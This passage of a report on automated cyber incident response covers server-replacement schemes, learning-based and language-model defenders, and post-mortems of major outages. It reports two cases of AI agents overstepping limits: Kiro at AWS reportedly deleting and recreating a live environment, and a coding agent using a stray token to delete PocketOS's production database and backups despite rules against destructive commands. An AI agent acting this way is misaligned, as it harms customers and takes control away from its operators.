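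Sood (2010) describes a version that restores each server every minute. Its operator needs to know how long the longest transaction takes, but doesn't need a description of the attack or the flaw. According to *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server security* (2008), a university press release, intruders copy data slowly to avoid detectors, which notice sudden surges, and each restoration interrupts the copying.

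The method seems to slow responses only modestly, at least for simple services. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, Bangalore and Sood (2009) tested a web application under various loads and reported little increase in response time. However, all these sources come from the method's inventors or their university, and one of the inventors, Sood, was also affiliated with the company SCIT Labs.

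The more often the timer triggers a replacement, the more it slows an intruder. Nagarajan and Sood attacked a test server with ready-made tools. In one scenario, a replacement that took 44 seconds interrupted the attacker's password guessing and forced another 166 seconds of work. An attacker who needs 166 seconds never finishes if the system cleans each server every minute. With a four-hour cycle, the exposure time the researchers used in another experiment, the extra work takes up only about 1% of the cycle, and an AI agent could keep repeating it.

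To counter repeated attacks, the researchers varied the image. Their "Diverse-SCIT" alternates between two web server programs, Apache and Nginx, so that an attack that works on one may fail on the other. This helps if the flaw is in the web server program, but not if it is in the shop's own software, which runs on both.

Scheduled replacement also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password that still works, and it erases evidence whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. Saving a copy of the disk before each replacement would produce 1,440 copies a day for a server replaced every minute. The shop would instead have to send its logs to another machine continuously and accept losing most of the other evidence.

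### Combining alerts with a schedule

In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) tested a system called TOLERANCE at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It runs several copies of a service and replaces a copy when security alerts indicate a high enough probability that an intruder controls it. It can also replace a copy after a maximum interval, which removes intruders that the alerts did not reveal.

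For each copy, the system calculates b, the probability of a compromise given all the alerts and replacements so far. The choice of when to act involves two goals: T, the average time from a compromise until replacement starts, should be short, and F, the share of time spent on replacements, should be small. The system minimises

η × T + F

where η is a number of at least 1 that expresses how much more the operator cares about speed. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best strategy is to replace the copy whenever b reaches a threshold.

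The threshold rises as the next scheduled replacement approaches, which is consistent with the formula for when acting is better than waiting. If the timer will replace the server in two minutes anyway, waiting is less harmful, so only a stronger alert justifies acting now.

The researchers tested the system against ten types of intrusion on 13 physical machines. The results below are for three copies of the service. "Reliable service" means that the number of failed or compromised copies did not exceed what the system could tolerate.

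| Replacement method | Average time until replacement starts | Reliable service | Time spent replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by alerts | 1.4 minutes | 99% | 9% |
| Every 15 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 97% | 6.5% |
| Every 25 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 93% | 4% |

Using alerts shortened the intruder's stay considerably but led to more replacements. The advantage depends on the detector, which Hammar and Stadler had fitted to 25,000 samples from their own test network. A company with a less accurate detector would get worse results, and an attacker could trigger false alerts to force needless replacements. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) points out that several older systems, including SCIT, could also run on alerts, though their designers never specified how.

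TOLERANCE also avoids snapshots. All copies process the same requests, and a new copy takes its data from others that agree. To tolerate f failed or compromised copies while it replaces k others, the system needs at least

2f + 1 + k

copies. With one bad copy and one replacement at a time, that is four. While the system replaces one, at least two of the remaining three are healthy, and a customer's software accepts an answer only if two copies give the same one.

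This would protect the shop's orders from an intruder who controls one copy of the database, but not from the intruder who stole a password. If that person logs in to the application server and cancels 1,000 orders, the request looks legitimate, so every copy of the database will carry it out.

### Building before deleting

A system can build the new environment before deleting the old one, or delete the old one first and build the new one in its place. Both orders give the same result if everything works. If the build fails, the old server and its evidence remain intact only when the system builds first.

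Deleting the old server first requires no spare capacity and lets the new server use the same name and address. This order is also the default in Terraform, a widely used tool for infrastructure as code. When Terraform can't change an item in place, it deletes the item before creating its replacement, unless an engineer has reversed the order in the settings.

If the shop's system builds the new web server first, it gives the server a new address, such as 10.0.1.11. The firewall will refuse the server's connections until the system adds rules for it. The separate addresses are useful because orders come from 10.0.1.11 and attacks from 10.0.1.10, so a firewall rule can now block the intruder without blocking orders.

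### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, an environment replacement reportedly went wrong at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. No intruder had prompted the replacement. Engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people told the *Financial Times* that the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours.

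Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

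The two accounts differ more about the cause than about the events. The Decoder reports that the tool had the same permissions as the engineer and that no second person had to approve the change. If so, Amazon is right that the access controls were at fault, and the newspaper's sources are right that the tool made a bad choice. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion without improving the tool's choice.

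Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The permissions would have allowed it, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a whole working environment to fix a problem in it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers AI agents.

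### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.

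The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete storage volumes. The volume turned out to hold the live database. With one command, the agent deleted the volume, including the backups that Railway stored in it, which Crane says took nine seconds. The company's rules for the agent prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested, but they were only text in its instructions.

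PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still paying for the service, although their accounts no longer existed.

Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the agent had used an older API that deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to that API.

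Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that tokens restricted to a single project did exist, but concedes that Railway hadn't made that option obvious. Either way, a customer in a hurry could easily create a token with access to everything.

### What carries over to security systems

Neither case involved an intruder or a security product, and two accidents can't show how often a security system would make a similar mistake. A replacement program that follows fixed steps also has far less freedom than these agents had. But an LLM agent responding to an intrusion would need some of the same permissions and have more reason to use them.

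PocketOS could have denied its coding agent the right to delete disks, because the agent's task never required it. TechRadar's opinion piece recommends never giving an agent in staging the credentials to reach live systems. A security system can't work under that restriction, because its job is to change live systems and often ends with wiping a server.

The shop can still require a person to approve wiping the old server. It can enforce this by giving the system an account with permission to isolate and build servers but not delete them. If the system gets the diagnosis wrong or an intruder takes over that account, the old server and its data still exist.

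It is also easier to mistake one environment for another during a replacement, because the shop briefly has two nearly identical web servers and the system is about to delete one. Names such as "web-old" and "web-new" do little to prevent the mistake, especially if the system has already replaced the server twice that night. Before any deletion, a separate program should check whether the machine has served customers in the past hour and block the deletion if it has.

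Backups need protection from the responder as well as from the intruder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends denying ordinary agents access to the accounts that control backups, preventing those agents from making many backups expire at once, and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy under a separate account, it could have restored its bookings without waiting for Railway.

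A delay before deletion probably has the smallest downside of these protections, since isolation already stops the intruder from using the old server. But 48 hours may be too short. If a system schedules a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it can be cancelled only until 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most of the people who would recognise a mistake are back at work.

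## How well machines choose a response

A system with permission to change firewall rules and replace servers still has to choose which to do, on which machine and in what order. At the invented shop, the analyst made these choices from a few log entries and a phone call. Researchers have built programs to make such choices and tested them on simulated networks, recorded incidents and working copies of networks.

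### Deciding without seeing the intruder

The threshold formula in the argument from speed covers one alert and one action. A full response is a series of actions, and each one changes what the defender can see and do next. Researchers usually model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

| Part of the model | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The true condition of every machine | Whether the intruder has reached the application server |
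| Observation | What the defender can see | Two failed logins |
| Belief | The probability of each possible state, given the observations so far | A 20% chance that the application server is compromised |
| Action | What the defender does next | Watch, block, isolate or rebuild |
| Cost | What the action and the delay cost | Lost orders and further damage |

The system should choose actions that minimize the expected loss over the whole response. Sometimes the best next action is to gather evidence.

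Suppose a compromised application server would contact an unknown address within ten minutes 60% of the time, and a clean one only 5% of the time. If the system watches for ten minutes and sees such a connection, its belief that the server is compromised rises from 20% to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If it sees no connection, the belief falls to about 10%.

Suppose that rebuilding the server costs $8,000 in lost orders and leaving an intruder on it costs $20,000. A system that has to decide immediately should leave the server alone, which costs 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000 on average. A system that watches first has a 16% chance of seeing a connection and rebuilding, and an 8% chance of seeing nothing and leaving a compromised server in place. Its average cost is 0.16 × $8,000 + 0.08 × $20,000 = $2,880. Watching is worth it if ten more minutes of intrusion cost less than the $1,120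 difference.

Monitoring helps only if an intruder and a harmless user produce different evidence. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes an administrator's routine health check that scans ports the same way an intruder does when looking for targets. If both trigger the same alert equally often, the alert doesn't change the estimated probability that an intruder is present.

The number of possible states also grows very quickly with the size of the network. Gao and colleagues list six recovery stages for each of 33 components, which gives 2^198 possible combinations, or about 4 × 10^59. To make the problem manageable, they assume that progress on one component is independent of progress on the others and track a separate probability for each stage. At the shop, this assumption would lose useful information, because evidence that the intruder read a password on the web server should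 also raise suspicion about the application server.

One formula defines the cost of an action as the number of compromised machines not yet recovered, multiplied by the time the action takes. If one machine takes 10 minutes to recover and another takes 40, starting with the quick one gives a total cost of 2 × 10 + 1 × 40 = 60, and starting with the slow one gives 2 × 40 + 1 × 10 = 90. The formula gives every machine the same weight, so a shop following it would repair a forgotten test server before its database if the test server were quicker to fix. It also counts only delay, so disconnecting every customer would have a low cost because it takes only a few seconds.

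### Training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a function that takes the latest observations and returns an action. The program starts by acting nearly at random, usually in a simulator. It receives a score after each action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The finished policy can choose almost instantly because the slow learning happened during training.

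Much of this research uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. CAGE-2, which Hammar and colleagues call a standard benchmark, simulates a patient intruder moving through a company's network. The defender can "remove" the intruder's programs from a machine while leaving it running, but this may fail if the intruder has gained administrator rights. The defender can also "restore" the machine to a clean state, which is more reliable but carries a fixed penalty because users cannot use the machine while it is being restored.

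The penalty for restoring a machine stops the program from restoring everything all the time. Suppose the program loses 1 point each time it restores a machine and 0.1 points for each step an intruder stays on it. Restoring is worthwhile if the intruder would otherwise stay for more than ten steps. But the program learns its trade-off from a fixed penalty, while the right penalty for a real business varies. Restoring a shop's web server, for example, costs far more on a Saturday afternoon than at four in the morning.

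Programs do well in this setting. Hammar and colleagues trained one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used method in recent work. It performed well on CAGE-2 after 10 to 20 minutes of training but needed retraining for each new incident. They also point out that CAGE-2 is limited to around 20 attacker actions and countermeasures, while a real responder may need to take an action outside that set.

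### From the simulator to a network

A policy can score well by relying on things that are true only in the simulator. Du and Kiekintveld list things that simulators leave out, including slow logins, actions that only partly work, services that depend on one another, and how ordinary users' traffic varies over time. A policy trained without dependencies between services might isolate the shop's application server because it has no information that orders pass through it.

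According to one account of the original 2021 CybORG report, policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator, a network that runs real software. They would probably succeed less often on a company's own network, because nobody designed it to match a simulator.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 that autonomous defenders must work in networks that differ from those they trained in, and called their capabilities "rudimentary and incomplete". *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025), a systematic review, still listed realistic training environments among the main gaps. It also found that researchers had yet to work out how such agents can explain their actions or keep learning as threats change. Unexplained actions are a particular problem without an analyst,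 because whoever later reads the log has to work out whether to undo them.

Researchers have made some progress on training agents that work on more than one network. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) used copies of a single trained agent to defend network segments of different sizes and layouts. The copies defended as well as ordinary PPO agents and used actions more efficiently. However, a simulator differs from a company's network in more than layout.

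Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender on eight virtual machines running real services, without a separate simulator. Every five seconds, it could isolate a machine, reboot it, record more detail in its logs, plant a decoy or do nothing. Software imitated users who browsed, logged in and copied files, and these users lost their connections if the defender isolated or rebooted the wrong machine. The defender lost points for the attacker's progress and for disrupting users.

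The tests used two scripted attackers. A cautious one left a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while a greedy one carried on if the target looked valuable. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow, an existing learning method | −102 | −76 |
| IQN, an existing learning method | −118 | −84 |
| Fixed rules based on expert practice | −138 | −88 |
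| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| No action | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer clearly beat the fixed rules. Against the cautious attacker, those rules did little better than random actions, which suggests that hand-written rules can work poorly against an attacker their writers didn't anticipate. But the combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from stopping attackers and how much from disrupting users less.

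Before the defender had identified its attacker, it also sometimes alternated between isolating a machine and rebooting it back into service. This interrupted users each time for no benefit, which would be expensive in a business. Du and Kiekintveld haven't yet measured how often this happens.

The system's training would be hard to repeat on a live network. It ran on eight copies of the network for three days, which allows at most about 4,300 practice attacks of eight minutes each, and no company can allow thousands of attacks on its live network for training. The training also used a record of the attacker's true actions, which a company under attack doesn't have. Du and Kiekintveld leave testing on a production network, with real users and attackers, to future work.

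### Planning with a language model

A language model can read the logs and propose any response it can put into words, so it doesn't need a simulator or a fixed list of actions. It may also propose an action that brings recovery no closer, such as patching a program that the server doesn't run. Hammar and colleagues call such an action "hallucinated". Their definition doesn't cover harm. Wiping the only copy of the shop's orders could count as progress, because it would remove an intruder from the database.

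They took a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters and trained it further on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. When an incident occurs, the system looks up current information about any vulnerabilities named in the logs and then chooses each action as follows:

1. The model proposes three actions.
2. For each action, it simulates three complete recoveries by predicting which of the six stages will be finished after each step.
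3. The system averages the number of steps in each set of three and picks the action with the lowest average.

Suppose the model proposes blocking 203.0.113.50, isolating the web server, or resetting every customer's password, and the simulated recoveries average 8, 6 and 9 steps. The system would isolate the web server because that recovery takes the fewest steps. This may well be the right choice, but it closes the shop, and the system compares only the number of steps, not the orders lost.

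If the model hallucinates 20% of its proposals and the errors are independent, all three will be useless only 0.8% of the time. The system must then recognise a useful one, using predictions from the same model. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will do so if

δ > 2 × η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from any useful action, J is the longest true expected recovery time, J′ is the longest predicted one, and η is the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2. If J and J′ are both 13 steps and every useful action saves at least one step, the guarantee requires η to be below 1/364, or about 0.003. The method can still work with a larger error, but the guarantee no longer applies.

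In the researchers' tests, proposing more actions reduced hallucinations, but much more slowly than the theory predicts under ideal conditions. They attribute this to the small number of simulations per action. Another possible reason is that the errors aren't independent, since a model that misreads a log may base all three proposals on the same misreading.

One study tested a method on logs from 25 recorded incidents and five false positives, and compared the method's plans with known good responses. An action with unnecessary steps counted as two steps instead of one.

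| System | Average recovery time in steps | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| Without looking up threat information | 14.7 | 4.1% |
| Without simulating consequences | 20.9 | 7.8% |
| Without the extra training | 25.7 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5, the best general model tested | 16.2 | 3.3% |

The extra training and the simulated consequences matter most. The method's advertised saving of up to 22% is relative to OpenAI's o3, and the saving relative to Gemini 2.5 is 17%. The difference in failed recoveries is too small to mean much. On CAGE-2, the method had no training for that incident but recovered about as quickly as the PPO program. Even so, Hammar and colleagues recommend that in most cases a person check its actions before they are executed.

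In a follow-up paper, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) describe a framework in which the system discards its proposed actions when they are inconsistent with known constraints or with its own predictions, and seeks outside feedback instead. This is a sensible safeguard, but a system running at night without an analyst also needs a safe default while it waits for that feedback.

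In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) added a check in which the agent predicts which alerts should appear after each action. If the real alerts differ substantially, the agent queries a second model, GPT-5.2, for a better explanation of the attack and plans again. The agent predicted all six recovery stages correctly in 98% of test cases. That accuracy is impressive, but probably too low to meet a condition as strict as the one in the example above.

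One paper reports that its agent recovered from incidents up to 23% faster than general models did. The paper measured speed in steps rather than minutes, and GPT-5.2 judged which steps were unnecessary. Since GPT-5.2 had also advised the agent during planning, it may have favoured plans that followed its own advice. Removing the agent's check against real alerts made only a modest difference, perhaps because most of the test incidents needed only about five actions.

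### The digital-twin study

Gao and colleagues ran the most complete test, using the 33-component network, which they adapted from an existing research platform. Their framework works out what happened, chooses a response and writes the commands, and a digital twin checks the work at two points. The twin is made of containers, which keep programs apart but, unlike virtual machines, share the core of one operating system.

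1. A language model reads the alerts and infers the attacker's steps.
2. The twin replays the inferred attack. If the effects differ from what the defender saw, the model revises its account once.
3. A planning program picks the compromised machine to recover first.
4. A second model proposes two actions for that machine and simulates two recoveries for each.
5. A third model turns every simulated action into commands, along with further commands to verify the result, and the twin runs them all.
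6. The system carries out the quickest action whose commands passed every check, and repeats the process until the machine is fully recovered.

If neither action passes, the system does nothing and the trial counts as a failure.

The researchers used three attacks of increasing difficulty, which they called novice, experienced and expert. In the expert attack, the intruder exploits a file-sharing server at the network's edge and works through two more services to reach another file-sharing server deep inside. They compared their framework with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

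| Attack | System | Planning | Execution | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Framework | 80 minutes | 44 seconds | 90% |
| Novice | GPT-5.5 (best general model) | 29 minutes | 67 seconds | 72% |
| Experienced | Framework | 103 minutes | 138 seconds | 88% |
| Experienced | Claude Opus 4.8 (best general model) | 74 minutes | 152 seconds | 67% |
| Expert | Framework | 107 minutes | 144 seconds | 86% |
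| Expert | Claude Opus 4.8 (best general model) | 80 minutes | 145 seconds | 60% |

The framework recovered the network more often than any general model in all three scenarios, and its lead grew as the attacks became more difficult. It usually needed six actions per machine, one for each recovery stage, while the general models used seven to fifteen.

At a recovery rate of 86%, about 3 in every 20 incidents would remain unrecovered. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, so it is hard to tell how precise that figure is. It also doesn't separate trials in which the system found no acceptable action from trials in which it acted and failed. This difference is important for an organisation without an analyst on duty, because a system that stops and calls someone has lost time, while one that changes half the network and then fails may have made recovery harder.

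After the revision, the model identified on average 60% of the steps in the novice attack, 87% in the experienced one and 100% in the expert one, but the recovery rate was highest for the novice attack and lowest for the expert one. In a companion paper, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) report recovery rates of around 90% and name wrong guesses about the attacker's tactics as the main problem to work on next. Wrong guesses can't explain the failures in the expert scenario, where the model identified every step. Those failures probably occur because a longer response has more chances to go wrong. If each machine recovers 97% of the time, all five machines in an incident recover only 86% of the time.

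The framework's recovery from 90% of novice attacks is also odd, because it had missed many of their steps. Thorough actions such as wiping a machine can remove footholds that nobody identified, and if that explains the result, it is a real strength. But the checks may have been too easy. The same model wrote the recovery commands and the commands to verify them, so it may not have tested for a foothold that the earlier steps had missed.

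The researchers used the same twin to help select the actions and to judge whether they had succeeded. If the twin is wrong about the network, the system will choose commands that work in the twin, and they will score well even if they would fail on the real network. Suppose the shop's twin doesn't include the connection to the card-payment company. An action that breaks this connection would pass the check before execution and count as a successful recovery afterwards. Running the chosen commands on a separately built network with its own tests would be more convincing. The researchers ran nothing on a production network, and their 86% success rate in the twin is probably an optimistic estimate of success on one.

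### What "machine speed" means here

In the digital-twin study, choosing the actions took 80 to 107 minutes, and carrying them out took 44 to 144 seconds in total. Supporters of automated response often say that it works at machine speed, but in this study that was true only of carrying out the actions. Choosing them took longer than the 29 minutes that the average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's figures needs to reach a second machine.

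The system would take its first action in less than 80 minutes, because it alternates between planning and acting. But it fully recovers one machine before starting on the next. If the shop's web server and application server were both compromised, the intruder could keep using the application server while the system contained, copied, cleaned, patched and restored the web server. A human team would normally try to contain both first.

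The planning model assumes that machines that are safe when the response begins stay safe. If an intruder spread to another machine during the 107 minutes, the plan would be out of date, and the recovery rates don't account for this possibility.

More computing power would help. The researchers used a single graphics processor, and Hammar and colleagues found that their own system could consider more actions in almost the same time when the work was spread over several processors. Gao, Hammar and Li's simpler agent, which has no twin to run, still took about 20 minutes to plan five actions. But execution would probably be slower outside the laboratory. Software can reset a small container in seconds, while copying a large server's disk for investigators can take hours.

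A practical system could use a fast method for containment and a slow one for recovery. A template or a trained policy can choose a temporary block within seconds, and the solver from Turin recalculates firewall rules in under seven seconds. Once the intruder is contained, the hour and a half a language model needs to plan the recovery matters much less, and a person has time to read the plan. Planning time is therefore a weak argument for removing the analyst from the later stages.

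### Harm to users and false alarms

Nie and colleagues note in their review of security agents that an agent's final success doesn't show whether it stayed within its scope or used the evidence faithfully. The scores for language-model planners also leave out the effect on the business. Gao, Hammar and Li instruct their model to avoid unnecessary disruption, but their score counts steps. The digital-twin study measures time and completed stages. Under either measure, a plan that closes a shop for an hour can score as well as one that keeps it open.

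Reinforcement-learning tests account better for the disruption a response causes, since CAGE penalises the defender for restoring machines and Du and Kiekintveld penalise it for every session it cuts off. Someone still has to set the size of these penalties. If the penalty for disruption is too low, the policy will isolate machines freely, and if it is too high, the policy will leave intruders alone. Reporting lost sessions and successful attacks separately would let each organisation decide how much weight to give each.

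These experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. Every trial in the digital-twin study began with a real attack, so the study couldn't test whether the system would repair a healthy network by mistake. On a real network most raw alerts are false, and often the best response is to do nothing. Hammar and colleagues included five false positives among their 30 test cases, but their published averages don't show how the system handled them.

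The agent that predicts alerts did worst on normal activity. Gao, Hammar and Li measured its predictions with an F1 score, which is 1 when the agent predicts every alert and adds no wrong ones. It scored 0.57 on normal activity, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 on the most common types of attack. The researchers explain that false alarms follow no pattern the model could learn. When there was no attack, the real alerts would therefore often differ from the predicted ones, and the agent could start looking for a different attack.

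## How automatic changes cause outages

Researchers have tested automatic responders almost entirely in laboratories. The best evidence of how automatic changes go wrong on live networks comes from outages at large internet companies. In each of the four cases here, a change that looked correct took down a service, and the company later published its own account. None involved an autonomous incident responder.

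| Case | Duration | Reach | What people did by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Almost 3 hours for the database service, 14.5 hours in all | One region, and the many services that depend on it | Repaired address records, restarted servers, switched off automatic failover |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | Customers with about 28% of its web traffic | Reversed the change |
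| Facebook, 4 October 2021 | About 6 hours | All its data centres | Travelled to the data centres and restarted systems |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about ten days to bring back 99% of machines | 8.5 million Windows machines | Deleted a file, often one machine at a time |

### Two programs with different information

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Other programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, which work independently in case one fails, put the plans into effect.

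On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime.
3. B applied the newest plan to every entry and began deleting plans that were much older.
4. A reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and overwrote the newest plan with its old one.
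5. B deleted A's plan because of its age, which removed every address from that entry.

New connections to DynamoDB in that region then failed. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could correct, so engineers had to repair them. The engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause and another hour and three quarters to restore the addresses.

Enactor A's check of its plan's age was correct at the time, but it was out of date when A applied the plan. AWS applied each update as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. This kept two Enactors from mixing their plans, but an Enactor could still apply an old plan. Repeating the age check inside the transaction would probably have prevented the outage.

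The invented shop could have the same fault if separate programs manage its firewall and its servers. Suppose the firewall program starts a job that lets customers reach only the web server at 10.0.1.10. Before the job finishes, the replacement program moves customers to a clean server at 10.0.1.11. The delayed firewall job then blocks customers from reaching the clean server, and both programs log a success.

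The AWS outage also disrupted automatic replacement. Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, replaces machines whose credentials have expired. That night, machines couldn't refresh their credentials before they expired, and AWS couldn't start new machines. The replacements stalled halfway and left customers' data unavailable. Operators finished the repairs more than 28 hours after the outage began. A replacement system should confirm that it can get a new machine before taking the old one out of service, because the problem that prompts a replacement may also prevent it.

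### A change that reached every server within seconds

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), its web application firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. In early December 2025, engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. They made the change using a system that rolls changes out gradually.

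An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, turning off the tool made the server skip the test rules, as intended, but later code still tried to read their results. There were none, so the server returned an error page instead of the customer's website.

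The engineers had followed the standard procedure for this switch, and it had worked before. But nobody had ever used it on this type of rule, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years.

The urgent protective change therefore went out cautiously, while a housekeeping change that seemed harmless went out everywhere at once. A response system could make the same mistake by testing new blocks carefully but disabling old rules without a test.

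Automated alerts arrived three minutes after the change, and the engineers reversed it 21 minutes later. If each server had tested itself and restored its old settings after two minutes, like the firewall with a rollback timer described earlier, most of the outage might not have happened.

Cloudflare had already suffered a longer outage on 18 November, when another security-related change spread to its whole network. It had started building a gradual rollout for such changes but hadn't finished. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) prioritized this work over everything else under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small".

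The company also plans to have its servers use a known good configuration, or pass traffic without scoring it, when they receive a corrupt file. This keeps websites running, but an attacker who corrupted the file could get past the scoring. The shop might accept that risk for its public pages but not for its database.

### A change that locked out the engineers

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private network called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), someone issued a command to assess the backbone's capacity during routine maintenance, and it disconnected every data centre. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. The company had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool.

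An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook ran its DNS servers at smaller sites, which announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. A site that loses contact with the data centres withdraws its announcement. This is sensible when one site has a broken cable, because users can go to another site. But the whole backbone was down, so all the sites withdrew their announcements at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers.

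Meta's engineers couldn't log in remotely because the normal route and the separate emergency network were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on DNS, which was unavailable. Meta had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), which describes it from the perspective of Meta's reliability team.

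The engineers also had to restore services slowly, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres and a sudden rise could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. They had practised this kind of restart in drills, but never for the loss of the whole backbone.

At the shop, the firewall protects the administrators' connection on port 22, but to log in they may also need a password store, a DNS server and a phone app that confirms the login. Blocking any of these could lock them out. The trial login after a firewall change should therefore start from scratch, without saved passwords or addresses.

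If the shop rented its servers from a cloud company, its administrators would also depend on that company's login page. During the AWS outage, many customers couldn't sign in to the management console for about an hour and a half or open support cases for almost three hours. An automatic block that went wrong in that period could have lasted until AWS recovered, unless the firewall itself had a rollback timer.

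### One faulty file on millions of machines

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, so a serious fault in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company released a small file meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to the file requiring 21 pieces of data when the software supplied only 20. The program that checked the file was also designed for 21, so it approved the file. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because none used the 21st piece.

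A check can't detect a mistake that it also contains. The digital-twin study had a similar weakness, since one model wrote both the commands and their checks.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike designed the smaller files to respond quickly to new threats, and it didn't promise staged releases for them until after the outage.

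Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that they had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. Less than 1% of all Windows computers were affected, but the disruption was wide because so many of them ran critical services, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

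### What carries over to incident response

AWS's programs acted without people, but they managed addresses and had nothing to do with intruders. At Cloudflare and Facebook, people started the change and software spread it. CrowdStrike's file helped detect attacks but didn't respond to them. These cases can't show how often an autonomous responder would break a network, especially since companies rarely publish detailed accounts of changes that went well.

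A responder at a single company couldn't cause an outage this large either. At worst, the shop's responder could shut down the shop. But a vendor that runs the same responder for thousands of customers, and updates all their policies together, could cause an outage as large as CrowdStrike's.

A stale check or a lost login can make a security system fail just as easily as a maintenance system, and, as with Kiro at Amazon, its permissions determine how much damage follows. Incident response is riskier in one respect, because a responder acts when the network is already in an unusual state. Cloudflare's switch failed the first time engineers used it in a new situation, and a responder at the shop might isolate a server only twice a year.

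Many responses are also much smaller than these four changes. A one-hour block on a single outside address affects little and ends by itself. The four outages are a stronger warning about isolating servers, changing firewalls that many systems share, and replacing environments.

### How one wrong block leads to more

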